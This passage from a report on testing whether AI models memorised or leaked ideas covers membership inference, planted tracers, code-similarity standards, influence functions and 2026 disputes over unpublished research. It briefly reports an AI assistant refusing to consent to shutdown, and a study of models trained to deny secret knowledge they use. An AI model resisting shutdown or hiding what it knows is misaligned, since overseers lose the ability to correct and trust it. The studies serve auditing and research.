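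Several details make that conclusion doubtful. GPT-4o did better on the paraphrases, which it had written. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the test, since far weaker models do better on MMLU. The averages are also inconsistent: the original scores average 61.5% across the models but 66.0% across the subjects, although both should summarise the same answers. Indirect questions are also harder for everyone, because the reader must first work out who or what they describe.

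In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on about 600 school science questions. Each model answered questions that the other had paraphrased, so that neither would benefit from its own style, and the answer options stayed the same. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points. The largest fall, from 84% to 74%, was for Mistral on the easier questions. But some of the paraphrases had added or lost information, which could itself cause wrong answers, and Navarro Carranza didn't check whether the questions were in the models' training data. Comparing these falls with those on newly written questions, which no model could have memorised, would help to separate memory from a general sensitivity to wording.

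#### Why a memorised idea passes the test

Perturbation tests have a more basic flaw as tests for leaked ideas. A fall in accuracy suggests that the model depended on the wording or on the particular numbers. A model that has memorised the idea itself may show no fall:

| How the model answers | Original question | Reworded question | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It links the exact wording to "18" | Right | Often wrong | Wrong |
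| It links the content of the question to "18" | Right | Right | Wrong |
| It memorised the method from one source | Right | Right | Right |
| It works out the method for itself | Right | Right | Right |

The last two rows, which are the cases that matter in a dispute over an idea, are identical. The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that this problem arises in practice. They trained a Llama model on one wording of the school maths problems, and it scored 95.3% on another. A tester who knew only the final model and tried both wordings would have seen the score fall by a few points at most, and might have concluded that the model hadn't memorised the answers.

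### Research proposals that reuse old methods

Research ideas have no answer key, so it takes an expert to decide whether two of them match. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to look for existing work behind 50 research documents written by AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them as new proposals, using a published system for generating ideas. The other 14 were proposals and papers that earlier studies had presented as good examples.

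Most studies of AI-written ideas ask experts how novel an idea seems. In the most careful earlier study, which introduced the idea-generating system, experts rated the AI's proposals as more novel than people's. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts then scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (each part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers), with 4 meaning that much of the method combined two or three earlier works.

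The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed 12 of these 18 cases (24% of the 50 documents). The confirmed cases include 5 of the 14 showcased examples.

One of those examples is the proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. An expert matched it step by step with a 2023 paper. The proposal builds a "resonance graph" where the paper has a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table showing how strongly each pair of items is connected. The other steps also correspond, and the paper's authors agreed with the assessment. Such a mapping is more informative than a single similarity score, because a reader can check each step and judge whether any solution to the problem would need it.

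#### What the detectors missed

The system that generated the proposals had its own plagiarism check, which searched the literature and removed only about 1% of them. To test detectors more systematically, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 published papers as new proposals. Two language models then tried to detect the plagiarism:

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
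|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The detectors could usually recognise a match when they had both documents, but they often failed to find the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, did worse, detecting none of the 36 disguised papers Gupta and Pruthi tested them on. All the test proposals were plagiarised, so the results don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original one.

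#### Reuse is not yet memorisation

The expert review is good evidence that AI systems present existing methods as new ones, but it doesn't show that the models had memorised them. The system that wrote the 36 new proposals first retrieved related papers and gave them to Claude, so a source paper may have been in the prompt. If it was, the idea fails the second condition for memorisation. In other cases, the model may have come up with a natural method on its own.

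The study also lacked a control group of proposals written by people. Experts who have been told to expect plagiarism may find it in human work too, since most research builds on earlier methods. Writing to the source authors reduced this bias, and in four cases lowered the score by at least two points. But those authors have their own reasons to see their work in someone else's proposal.

### Open problems with published answers

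An AI system's solution to an open problem can also contain something already published. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* (2026) describes a case in quantum cryptography. The problem was about unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that nobody can split it into two copies that both reveal the message later. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student, and Amit Sahai, a professor, had heard the same question at a research institute. Ragavan worked on it alone, and Sahai worked with another professor, Prabhanjan Ananth. Both sides used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and submitted proofs of the same result 3 hours and 18 minutes apart.

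Just before posting the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that the construction gave the stronger security researchers had been looking for.

The model may have learned the construction from Broadbent's paper or found it independently. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was an obvious thing to look into, which makes the match weaker evidence of memorisation. Either way, it wouldn't be a leak, because the construction was public, unlike the unpublished work in the 2026 disputes over the Navier–Stokes equations, non-sofic groups and an enzyme. The two nearly simultaneous proofs show that people who use the same model can reach the same result without seeing each other's work. In a dispute, a tester should check what the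 model gives people with no connection to either side.

Searching the literature is the usual check on whether an AI's solution is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a study in which researchers used AI to go through 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. They counted 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed new, and the researchers found existing solutions to the other eight problems in the literature. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that when an AI system solved another of these problems in January 2026, a contributor who had often found earlier sources for such solutions searched for one without success.

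A search like this can only find published sources, so if it finds nothing, the model may have solved the problem independently or learned the solution from somebody's private notes.

### Code and independent creation

Programmers face the same question whenever a model writes code like theirs. Under American copyright law, someone who can't prove that a defendant had access to their work may still win if the similarity is so striking that it rules out independent creation. Xu and colleagues looked for a measurable version of this rule for code. They had WizardCoder, a model with public training data, complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that were almost certainly not in it.

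Similarity alone didn't separate the two groups, because the model sometimes wrote an unseen function exactly as its author had. Xu and colleagues therefore combined four requirements:

- The original function has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, which reflects the number of decision points in the code, is more than 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6 on at least one of three measures.
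- At least one comment is identical.

The comment requirement works because comments explain code to human readers and don't affect what it does. Programmers can word them as they like, so two identical comments share an arbitrary choice of wording.

In the original test, 24 functions met the standard, all from the training data. Xu and colleagues then repeated the test on new functions, using WizardCoder and a second model, and 33 met the standard, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers, who didn't know where the code came from, ruled out independent creation for an average of 32 of the 33 pairs.

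The standard is strict, and it misses most memorised functions. In the repeat test, WizardCoder met it for 31 of 10,000 functions it had seen and none of 10,000 it hadn't. Zero in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, so a match raises the odds of copying by a factor of at least about ten, and possibly far more. Accidental matches may also be more common for today's models, which write much better code than WizardCoder. When Xu and colleagues applied the standard to 14 models and a set of widely reused functions, even the top performers met it in only 0.88% to 2.01% of cases.

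#### Comparing what programs do

The LiCoEval standard depends on matching text, so it would miss a program that had the same logic in a new form. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compares behaviour instead. Its experiments gave each model the opening line of a function from its training data, along with the preceding code, and let it write the rest. An AI agent then ran the original and the new version on ten inputs. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

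1. The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Their text was not closely similar.
3. A reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model, didn't produce equivalent code.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, depending on the model and the programming language. For the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, a text comparison would have missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model reorganised the code completely but matched 80% of the outputs, while the reference model matched none. Those values are strong evidence of memorisation because programming skill would not produce them.

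The evidence is weaker for functions with more predictable logic. The reference model had missed a whole stage of training, not just the functions under test, so the later model may simply have been better at programming. The functionally matched Python code also had an average of 83 semantic duplicates in the training data, compared with 14 for code that didn't match, so the model may have learned the logic from many similar programs, none of which was essential.

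#### Rewrites and independent versions

A 2026 dispute raised the opposite question of whether a low similarity score can prove independence. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, used an AI agent to rewrite the library and released the result under a more permissive licence. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a program for detecting copied code, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

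Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested the argument that code with a low similarity score was written independently. They had AI agents rewrite six open-source projects while the agents could see the original code. Of 54 rewrites from the ground up, 42 had a JPlag similarity below 25%, and 22 were no more similar to their original than unrelated projects can be to each other. Scores also varied widely by chance, with three runs of the same agent on the same project, under the same instructions, giving 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Someone who wanted their code to look independent could run the agent three times and publish the version with the lowest score.

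The team then looked for subtler traces of the originals, such as distinctive names, constants and outside libraries. The rewrites kept 48% of these details on average, while unrelated projects contained only 13% of them. This gap is not good evidence of copying, because programs that do the same job share many of these details anyway. Any program that swaps faces in videos, for example, needs much the same libraries. One of the researchers wrote a new version of each project from a description of what it should do, without copying the original. On a slightly different set of details, these independent versions shared 49.7% with the originals, compared with 44.5% for the rewrites.

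The comparison is rough because each project had only one independent version, and its author extended all six versions after the team had seen some early results. It still shows why a tester needs controls that solve the same problem.

American courts make a similar correction. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the court compared two programs only after setting aside the elements that efficiency or outside constraints had dictated. The rewritten program came from a "clean room", in which one team describes what a program should do and another, which never sees the original code, writes a new one. A company can similarly keep the original out of an AI agent's workspace, but it can't remove what the model already learned of the code in training. In the experiments by Moumoula and colleagues, the session records showed that the agents had seen the originals, but the similarity scores and shared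 details did not.

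## Evidence when the model cannot be retrained

Only a frontier chatbot's developer can retrain it with one source left out, and even the developer would rarely repeat a whole training run to settle a complaint. Testers therefore usually have to work with the finished model. They may have access only to its answers, or also to its token probabilities, weights or training data, and this access determines how many of the three conditions for memorisation they can check.

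### Outputs only

Most people who suspect a leak can only ask the chatbot questions. That is enough to check the first condition, because an expert or a model judge can compare the answers with the content units.

They can only partly check the second condition. They know what they typed, but the provider may have added hidden instructions or retrieved web pages. To find out whether the idea is common knowledge, they can ask the same question of other companies' models and an older version of the chatbot, released before the researcher wrote the notes. If the older version also gives the idea, a model can reach it without the notes. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence of a leak, because the newer version may simply be better at mathematics.

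The third condition usually cannot be met unless the answer repeats an arbitrary detail that a model would be very unlikely to produce on its own. An owner can add such details in advance.

#### Invented facts as tracers

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, propose hiding invented facts in documents so that the documents' owner can later ask a chatbot about those facts. Their main example is an invented dish called Heritage Pie. A language model lists 50 plausible values for each of four attributes, and a random draw picks one value from each list, giving a pie from Argentina with pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then writes many different documents about the pie. The owner places these in web pages where readers won't see them but a program collecting training data will.

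The varied wording helps the tracers get past filters that remove repeated text. Among 25 of these documents, the longest repeated phrase was "The Heritage Pie is a", far too short to trigger a filter that detects shared runs of 50 words.

To test the tracers, the team continued training OLMo 7B, an open model, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text plus 1,000 documents about the pie. They then fine-tuned it on general-knowledge questions and asked about each attribute 100 times. The model answered correctly 76.5% of the time.

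The random draw makes it possible to calculate how likely this is to happen by luck. Suppose a model has never seen the documents but tends to answer "Argentina" to any question about a pie. The draw was independent of that habit, so it had only a 1 in 50 chance of picking Argentina. If the model gives one answer for each attribute, the chance that at least two of the four are right is about 0.23%. The chance that all four are right is 1 in 50⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million.

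Cui and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was 15.78 standard deviations above the average for randomly chosen attributes. On a normal curve, such a result would be far rarer than 1 in 6.25 million. But the attributes were drawn only once, from four lists of 50, so the evidence can't be stronger than 1 in 6.25 million, even if the model is asked 100 times. This is still overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the documents.

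An owner would find it much harder to get this result from a commercial model. The 1,000 documents made up roughly 0.5% of the added training text, and the same share of a 15-trillion-token training set would be about 75 billion tokens. In experiments on small models, the tracers became weaker as the team added more ordinary text. The owner also has to keep the facts secret, because a future model could learn where Heritage Pie comes from by training on the paper that introduced it.

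A successful tracer shows that the developer used the owner's documents, or copies of them, but not that the model learned a particular idea from them. A tracer inside the idea would be more informative. In the earlier proof about ten consecutive numbers with no primes, the notes multiplied 27,720 by an unnecessary 17. If the mathematician had drawn that multiplier at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000, a model that hadn't seen the notes would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. However, a model could leak the method with a different multiplier, so failing to find a match wouldn't show that the notes had no effect.

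### Token probabilities

Some companies' interfaces also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and anyone can compute the probabilities of all tokens for an open model. These probabilities help with the first condition because a tester can measure how probable a given wording of the idea is, even if it would almost never appear in a sample. The main tool for the third condition is membership inference, the statistical test of whether a text was in the training data.

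The basic version uses the model's average loss on a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it).

If the model gives every token in one text a probability of 50%, its loss on that text is 0.69. If it gives every token in another text 25%, its loss is 1.39. A tester who sets the threshold at 1 would conclude that the model trained on the first text but not on the second. But a standard form letter has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it, so better tests subtract the loss of a reference model that didn't train on the text.

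Researchers commonly report two measures of how well such a test works. The AUC is the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate is the share of training texts the test identifies when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only 1% of other texts. The detection rate matters more in a dispute over one document.

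#### The trace of a single document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much evidence one document can leave under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training, adding one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs and using a coin flip to choose which one. The control was the developer's version of the model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents.

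Training once on a new document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. This effect was clear across thousands of documents but too small to identify most of them individually. Even with the control model, the AUC was 0.77 and the detection rate was only 3.8%. A refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8%. For arXiv papers that appeared eight times, the detection rate was 79%, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

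An owner with several documents can combine the evidence from them. With the control model as the reference, the test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level. With an earlier version of the model as the reference, which is closer to what an outsider might have, it needed 87 pairs. Post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot, left 89% of the average effect in place.

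The comparison texts have to come from the same field as the text being tested. ArXiv papers that neither model had seen also became about 4% more probable per token in the new model, because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This increase is larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test falsely identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A geometer who compared their notes with ordinary prose could make the same mistake if the model had trained on a lot of other geometry.

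#### When the training data held a paraphrase

A model's loss on a text depends on the exact wording, so training on a paraphrase may barely change the loss on the original. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* whether a developer could use this to hide what a model had trained on. Their system rewrites a document's prose but keeps its headings, citations and code. It produces several versions and picks the one that best balances similar meaning with different wording. A harsher variant also removes the headings and replaces names, numbers and dates with placeholders.

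The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on original or rewritten texts from five collections, including Wikipedia and arXiv, then tested it with the originals. The table averages the results over the five collections:

| Test | Measure | Trained on originals | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on paraphrases without facts or headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | AUC | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Loss | Detection rate | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
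| Comparison with a reference model | AUC | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Comparison with a reference model | Detection rate | 17.2% | 5.8% | 2.4% |

Paraphrasing cut the best test's detection rate by two-thirds in models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Paraphrasing weakened the tests less in models fine-tuned by updating all the weights, where AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8.

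Ertan and colleagues argue that the tests failed even though the models kept the underlying knowledge, but their evidence is weak. Model judges scored Llama's answers 47.8 on average before fine-tuning, 49.5 after fine-tuning on the original texts and 52.8 after fine-tuning on paraphrases. Training on the originals added only 1.7 points, so the questions can hardly measure how much of the texts a model has learned. Planted facts, like those in Hubble, would have made a better check. The last column is also less surprising than it looks, because those models trained on texts with much of the content removed.

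Membership inference can also wrongly flag a text that was never in the training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied news articles that several outlets had published with small changes. A test set to flag only 1% of articles missing from the training data, on the assumption that near-copies were missing too, flagged 99.7% of them when near-copies were present. A simpler test, set to flag 5%, flagged 88% when near-copies were present but only 10% when the data contained paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the articles. With heavier fine-tuning, paraphrases also changed the scores substantially.

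Liu and colleagues recommend that testers claim only that a model has seen some version of a text, unless they can rule out near-copies. This may be enough for someone worried about a leaked idea, if every version comes from the same source. But the test responds so weakly to paraphrases that it will miss many of the copies that matter most.

#### The unknown false-positive rate

The researchers in these experiments knew what their models had trained on, but someone who accuses a company of training on a text doesn't. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an ordinary membership test can't support such an accusation. To make a convincing case, the accuser has to know the test's false-positive rate, the probability that it would flag the text if the model hadn't trained on it. Measuring that rate directly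 requires retraining the model without the text, which the accuser can't do.

Testers have tried using texts published after the model's training. These are certainly new to the model, but they mention newer events and may differ in style. Choosing texts from just before and just after the training cut-off reduces these differences, but few documents qualify, and the company may have stopped collecting from their source well before the cut-off.

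A less obvious flaw in comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts is that the model may have learned about the published version from other sources. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text about Harry Potter than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. This objection is serious when testing whether a company copied the book, but weaker for concept leakage, because those pages all derive from the novels.

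Zhang, Das and colleagues also offer a solution, which is to plant random content before the company collects the text. For example, a news publisher could draw an identifier from a list of 1,000 and hide it in an article. It would later compute the model's loss on all 1,000 identifiers and accuse the company only if the real one is among the k lowest. The false-positive rate is then at most

k / (number of identifiers on the list).

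With k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. This bound doesn't require knowledge of the training data, because only ten identifiers can be among the ten lowest for any given model, and the publisher drew the real one independently of the model. The guarantee fails if the real identifier spreads to other pages, so it should be something nobody has a reason to repeat.

Cui and colleagues use a related test when token probabilities are available. They compare the loss on the true statement about Heritage Pie with the losses on 1,000 statements that name other countries or ingredients, and compute

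z = (loss on the true statement − average loss on the others) / standard deviation of the others.

If the true statement has a loss of 2.5, and the other statements have an average loss of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then z is −2.5. This is below the threshold of −1.7, which an untrained model would fall below by chance about 5% of the time. The OLMo model scored −5.4 before fine-tuning on questions and −4.6 afterwards.

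A researcher has to add random content to an idea before disclosing it, so the technique can't help someone who has already typed an unmarked idea into a chatbot. The argument about false-positive rates still applies in that case.

#### Recovering partly memorised text

Membership inference can also help extract text. Greedy decoding fails to reproduce a passage as soon as the model doesn't rank the true next token first. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) measures how often this happens by feeding a model a training passage and counting how many of the last ten tokens the model doesn't rank first.

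Pythia 6.9B predicted every token correctly in an average of 10.5% of the training passages. It made at least one error in each of the other 89.5%, so greedy decoding couldn't recover them. Chen and Shokri call all of these passages partially memorised, but that label is too broad because it includes passages where the model got nearly every token wrong. A model trained on English will also predict some tokens correctly in a text outside its training data. Passages with only one or two errors, which are better candidates for memorisation, made up about 19%.

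Their method, membership decoding, looks for tokens that the model finds much more probable than a small reference model does. It takes the model's 20 likeliest tokens and picks the one with the highest score,

score = 2p / (1.5r + 0.5),

where p is the token's probability in the target model and r its probability in the reference model. In an invented example, a common word has a probability of 0.50 in both models, while the true word has 0.42 in the target model and 0.02 in the reference model. Greedy decoding picks the common word. Membership decoding gives it a score of 0.80 and the true word 1.58, so it picks the true word.

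The method recovered 9.1% of the passages with one error and 0.2% of those with two. But it recovered only 87.1% of the passages that greedy decoding gets entirely right, so it is best used alongside greedy decoding. The results show that some text can be extracted even when an ordinary test finds none. However, the tester has to supply the true beginning of the passage, and the method recovers tokens rather than ideas, so a paraphrase counts as a failure.

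### Weights

A tester who has the weights can run the model privately, with no hidden instructions or web pages in the prompt. This lets them properly check half of the second condition. They can also try to estimate the third condition by calculation.

#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how adding or removing a training document would change a model's output, without retraining the model. The calculation starts from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on a text. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one tends to make the other more probable.

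*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, a 2026 paper on a related method, describes the standard formula as a Hessian-adjusted dot product of two gradients. In symbols, the influence of a training document x on an output y is

I(x, y) = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x),

where g(x) and g(y) are the gradients of the loss on each text. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Dividing by it gives more importance to weights that the rest of the training data leaves free to move. A positive influence means that giving x more weight in training would make y more probable.

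For example, an invented model might have two weights, with g(y) = (3, 1) and g(x) = (2, −1). Its loss curves twice as sharply for the first weight as for the second, so H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The influence is then (3 × 2)/2 + (1 × −1)/1 = 2. A real model has billions of weights, which makes its full Hessian too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, developed an approximation of influence functions that works on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do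 with its meaning. One was about the election of an Anglican bishop. For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the refusal but had a similar theme. They included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal doesn't want the crew to leave, and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

The results of Grosse and colleagues suggest that a large model's answer can depend on documents that no word search would connect with it. They also found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of texts. However, a document can share an answer's theme without containing its idea. For example, a story about survival may contain no argument against being shut down.

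#### How far to trust the estimates

Grosse and colleagues note that influence estimates poorly match what happens when researchers retrain a neural network. The estimates are better suited to a narrower question about small changes near the model's existing weights. The team also searched only a fraction of the training data, used only some of each model's weights, and didn't cover fine-tuning. Their estimates fell almost to zero when two key phrases appeared in the opposite order, even though a reader would recognise the same content.

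Later tests were often discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting training examples.

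*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to check attribution methods. One trains models on random subsets of the data and compares their outputs with the method's predictions. The other tests whether the method ranks documents known to support a fact above the rest. A method could pass the second check just by finding documents on the right subject. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports a problem of this kind, in which the top-ranked examples are relevant on average but don't always have the specific property the tester is looking for.

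A researcher could compute the influence of their own notes on an open model's answer, but a high result wouldn't show that the notes were in the training data. The formula estimates how training on the notes would affect the answer, whether or not the model trained on them. To use the result as evidence of a leak, the researcher also needs to know what the model trained on.

#### Hidden knowledge in activations

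Access to the weights also lets a tester examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In the 2025 study *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it when asked. One model wrote replies that suited a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Tools that translate activations into words or recognisable concepts helped an auditor guess the secret, and so did writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Such methods could reveal an idea that a model has stored but doesn't normally output. They can't show where the idea came from, and a short secret that researchers deliberately trained into a model is probably much easier to find than the steps of a proof.

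### Training data

The developer can search for the source directly. The simplest tools match words. OLMoTrace, for example, highlights passages in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. Anyone can easily verify such a match, whereas an influence score depends on several approximations. However, word matching can miss paraphrases. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for overlaps of at least 40 words with their test documents, and they warn that heavily paraphrased copies may remain.

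To search by meaning, a developer who receives a complaint about a leaked proof could:

1. Break the proof into content units, and describe each in both specific and general terms.
2. Convert the training documents and stored conversations into embeddings, and retrieve the few hundred closest to each description.
3. Have a model judge, and then a mathematician, decide which of them contain the idea.
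4. Check the company's records to see which of these documents entered training, at what stage and how many times.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched only 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data in this way, so a full search would take much more work. Even a full search could miss the same method applied to a different subject, and the developer may no longer have conversations that users have deleted.

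The fourth step is essential because a stored conversation isn't necessarily training data. If the company's records show that it finalised the training data before the conversation, the model can't have learned the idea from that conversation. Liu and colleagues recommend relying on such records, including access logs and signed lists of training files, when a test of the model alone can't identify the exact source.

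Finding the idea in the training data shows that the model was exposed to it, but not that the model used it. In the earlier invented example, a model would give a good research idea 40% of the time without training on the researcher's notes and 67% of the time after training on them. Suppose the developer finds the notes in the training data, and the model gives the idea. If training on the notes never makes the idea less likely, the chance that the model would not have given it without them is 27/67, or about 40%. The search can also find other sources, such as a published paper with the same proof, which would make it less likely that the notes mattered.

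A developer that finds the notes can test further by repeating only part of the training run. Banaei and colleagues started from a saved copy of a model trained on 4 trillion tokens and repeated only the next stage, of 50 billion tokens. If a conversation entered only during fine-tuning, the developer could repeat fine-tuning several times with the conversation and several times without it, then compare how often the resulting models give the idea. This is the most direct test of the third condition available for a large model, but usually only the developer can run it.

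### The three conditions by level of access

In this table, each row assumes that the tester also has the access in the rows above it:

| What the tester can reach | Does the output express the content? | Did the prompt or common knowledge supply it? | Would it have been less likely without the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | An expert or a model judge can decide | Partly checkable, since the provider may add hidden text to the prompt | Only arbitrary details or randomly chosen tracers give strong evidence |
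| Token probabilities | Also checkable for wordings too rare to appear in samples | Partly checkable, as above | Membership inference gives weak evidence about one text, and paraphrasing weakens it further |
| Weights | Activations may also reveal content that the model doesn't output | The tester controls the whole prompt but still has to judge what is common knowledge | Influence functions give a rough estimate, useful only if the source was in the data |
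| Training data and logs | Checkable, as above | The developer can read the full prompt and search for other sources | Records can rule a source out or show exposure, but showing its effect requires repeating at least one stage of training |

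## Disputes in 2026 over unpublished research shared with chatbots

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced results from their models that closely resembled unpublished work in three fields. In each case, the researchers behind that work had discussed it with the company's chatbot. They asked whether the model had learned from their conversations, but none claimed to have proof. They could see the published results but not the training data, logs or weights, which the companies held.

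### Buckmaster and Alpöge: the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning that its speeds grow without limit in a finite time. A blow-up is called forced if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and unforced otherwise. Mathematicians ask the same question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

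Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on forced blow-ups as a private collaboration. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcement, Willison, Scientific American and Smithsonian Magazine:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
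|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough, a forced blow-up for the Euler equations |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | Its agents prove a forced blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations |
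| 6 September | OpenAI finishes a computer check of the proof and offers the pair a joint release |
| 7 September | Just before midnight in New York, the pair publish their results |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |
| 9 September | OpenAI issues a stronger denial |

The breakthrough came 13 days before training began, so the pair's drafts could have entered the training data, although OpenAI may have finished assembling that data much earlier. But training continued while the agents worked, and OpenAI moved them to a further trained version partway through, so it could also have added new data after 28 August.

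Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work by any means before publication. It thought the pair's data was unlikely to have contributed through training, but wrote that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped to improve its models.

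The next evening, Smithsonian Magazine reports, OpenAI told *The New York Times* that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training. This statement is much narrower than the first and doesn't contradict it. It leaves out Alpöge's prompts, OpenAI's other products, and anything Buckmaster typed before early July, when the project had already been running for most of a year.

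If the later statement is right, the finished Euler proof can't have reached the model through Buckmaster's Codex sessions, though earlier drafts could still have revealed the approach. In the statement, as Smithsonian Magazine quotes it, OpenAI gives a conclusion but doesn't say which records it checked or how. If the data for every stage of training was final before July, that would rule out any effect on training, and OpenAI could demonstrate this with a dated list of training files.

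### Thom: non-sofic groups

At the start of August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its model Astra. One of them settled a 27-year-old question by constructing the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way.

The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* (2026) reports that Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, and a colleague had worked on the same mathematics with ChatGPT in the months before the announcement. Thom emailed two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck, to ask whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while it worked.

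Thom was right to ask these questions separately. If the model had retrieved his chats during the task, that would be a breach of confidentiality but not memorisation, and it would appear in the access logs, whereas training on the chats might not. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom has since called OpenAI's answer about training misleading, and that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

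Thom's own publications could also explain the similarity. According to Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers that Thom co-wrote, published in 2016 and 2019. A model with access to those papers but not his chats could therefore produce mathematics that looked like his private work. The overlap would count as a leak only if it included something that was in the chats but not in the papers, such as the decision to combine the two ideas in that way.

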